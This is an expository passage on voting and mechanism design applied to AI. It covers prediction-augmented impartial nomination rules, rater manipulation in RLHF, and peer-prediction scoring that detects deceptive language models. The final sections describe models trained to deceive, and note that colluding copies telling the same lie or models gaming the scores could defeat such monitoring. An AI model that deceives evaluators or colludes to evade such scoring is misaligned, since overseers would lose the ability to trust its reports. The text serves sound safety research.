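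They judge a rule by two numbers:

- **Consistency** is the share of the highest nomination total that the rule guarantees when the prediction is right.
- **Robustness** is the share it guarantees however wrong the prediction is.

Always appointing the predicted person has a consistency of 1 and a robustness of 0. The permutation rule ignores the prediction and scores 1/2 on both. It lines people up at random and counts only nominations from people earlier in the line, so a favourite who comes early loses most of their support. Cembrano and colleagues therefore have the predicted winner arrive late, at a fixed time ρ that the authority sets between 1/2 and 1, while everybody else arrives at a random time between 0 and 1.

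If the prediction is right, each of the favourite's nominators arrives before the favourite with probability ρ. The rule always chooses somebody with at least as many nominations from earlier arrivals as the favourite has, so its consistency is ρ.

If the prediction is wrong, the true favourite arrives at a random time. An ordinary nominator arrives before the favourite with probability 1/2. The wrongly predicted person arrives before the favourite with probability 1 − ρ, the chance that the favourite arrives after time ρ. In the worst case this person is the favourite's only nominator, so the robustness is 1 − ρ.

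With ρ = 0.8, the rule guarantees 80% of the top total on average if the prediction is right and 20% if it is wrong. When people may name as many others as they like, no impartial rule for one seat offers a better trade-off, because the two shares cannot add up to more than 100%. If the prediction is nearly correct and the predicted person has 90% of the top total, the guarantee is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%.

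An authority could get the same two guarantees by appointing the predicted person 60% of the time and using the ordinary permutation rule otherwise. But if everyone else nominated a candidate who was not the predicted person, that method would pass over the candidate at least 60% of the time. The new rule would choose that candidate unless they were first or second in the line.

The trade-off is better when everybody names exactly one person. The authority can then put the predicted winner last, which guarantees the full top total if the prediction is right and half of it if the prediction is wrong. Without a prediction, the permutation rule guarantees 2/3 of it. In the chair election with honest ballots, B wins in 74 of the 120 orders without a prediction and in all of them when B is correctly predicted to win. If the prediction wrongly names A, B wins a third of the time and A wins otherwise,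 so the winner averages 2.3 nominations out of a possible three.

Using predictions sacrifices even less robustness when there are more seats. With two seats, the authority runs through a fixed order forwards and backwards, as described earlier, and puts the two predicted winners at opposite ends. This raises consistency to 1 and keeps robustness at 1/2. With more seats, the authority puts each predicted winner in a separate group, assigns the others to groups at random and chooses one person from each group.

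| Seats and ballots | Share if the prediction is right | Share if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One seat, any number of names, ρ = 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| One seat, one name each, ρ = 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Two seats, any number of names | 1 | 0.50 |
| Ten seats, any number of names, ρ = 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| Ten seats, any number of names, ρ = 1 | 1 | 0.53 |

These rules help against unlucky orders but not against shared errors. The prediction concerns who has the most nominations, so a model that repeats the voters' mistakes counts as accurate. An expert who can see that all the voters are wrong cannot overrule them, because the prediction only affects whose nominations the rule counts. The prediction also has to come from a source independent of the candidates, because a candidate's sister model could bring back the favouritism the rule was meant to prevent.

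### Steering a model through its training

People can also bias a learned evaluator deliberately. Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters compare pairs of responses and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. A rater who cares how the finished model behaves can misreport their preferences.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows how this works with two people and two possible responses. In an adaptation of its example, response *a* scores 1/2 for usefulness and 1/2 for caution, while response *b* scores 3/4 for usefulness and 0 for caution. The first person values only usefulness and the second only caution. Response *a* is worth 1 in total and *b* is worth 3/4, so if both people are honest, the model learns to give *a*.

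The first person can do better by pretending to dislike caution as much as they like usefulness. Response *a* then appears to give them no benefit, so its total falls to 1/2 and *b* wins with 3/4. The first person's benefit rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the second person gets nothing. Even with more people, a single liar can make an existing training method produce an almost worthless model in the worst case.

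Making the training strategyproof can greatly reduce its benefit. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method achieves at most 1/*h* of the best possible average benefit, where *h* is the number of people giving feedback. They recast the training problem as an election and apply the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that the method must either follow one person, whom all the others may disagree with, or choose between two fixed responses that may both be bad.

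They avoid this problem by assuming that the model can adjust each feature of its responses, such as usefulness or caution, independently. Their method estimates the weight each person gives each feature and takes the median. People gain little by exaggerating, as with the median vote on how strict a chair should be. The method also allows for the worst weights consistent with the data.

If there are *d* features and each person makes *c* comparisons, the most that anyone can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(*d*/*c*), ignoring logarithms and assuming that the comparisons cover the possible responses well. Four times as many comparisons therefore halve the bound. The result falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to

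√(*d*/*h*) + *h*√(*d*/*c*).

Adding people reduces the first term but increases the second. If the number of people doubles, each person must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term constant. That may be feasible for a company with thousands of paid raters, but much less so for a regulator that wants 20 specialists to train an evaluator of dangerous capabilities.

### Peer prediction for language models

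Peer prediction scores reports by how they relate to other reports. One advantage of using it with models is that a developer can use the score as the training signal.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score a model's answer by how much it helps a third model, called the expert, to predict somebody else's answer. If *s* is the answer under evaluation and *t* is the other model's answer, the score is

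ln Pr(*t* given *s*) − ln Pr(*t*).

Suppose the expert initially gives *t* a 20% chance. If reading *s* raises this to 50%, the score is ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.92. If a misleading *s* instead lowers it to 10%, the score is about −0.69. The expert doesn't need to know the right answer. A correct answer can score well even when the other model is wrong, because someone who understands a tricky question can often guess which mistake others will make.

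In one experiment, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it with peer prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Retraining with the verdicts of an ordinary 7-billion-parameter AI judge worked less well. In tests of whether scores could reveal which models were deceptive, ordinary judges did worse than guessing when the deceivers were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened and still worked when the deceivers were more than 100 times larger. This is promising for safety panels, which may have to assess models more capable than any evaluator they trust.

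The theory behind it is less reassuring. Honesty is an equilibrium, and the best-paid one, if all the models share the same prior beliefs about how answers relate to one another. If their beliefs differ, honesty is still nearly optimal with a large and varied enough group. The proof requires both the number of experts and the number of models under evaluation to be at least

(16(*I* + *L*)/ε) × ln((*I* + *L*)/ε + |*A*|/δ).

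Here *I* limits how much one answer can reveal about another, *L* limits how far the models' beliefs differ, ε is the largest acceptable gain from lying, |*A*| is the number of possible answers and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With *I* = *L* = 1, ε = 0.1, four possible answers and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires almost 1,500 experts and as many models under evaluation. Smaller groups may do well in practice, as they did in the experiments, but the theorem does not cover them.

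Models could also try to manipulate the scores. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) studies this for a related family of scores and finds that some measures can certify a high score from a few samples, while others may need more and more samples for each additional bit of information.

Qiu and colleagues' theorems also don't cover collusion. In the retraining experiment, the scores came from four copies of one model, and only one copy had instructions to deceive. The three honest copies would have helped the expert predict one another's answers, which made the deceiver stand out. If three copies had told the same lie, their answers would probably have predicted one another just as well, and the honest copy might have received the lowest score.
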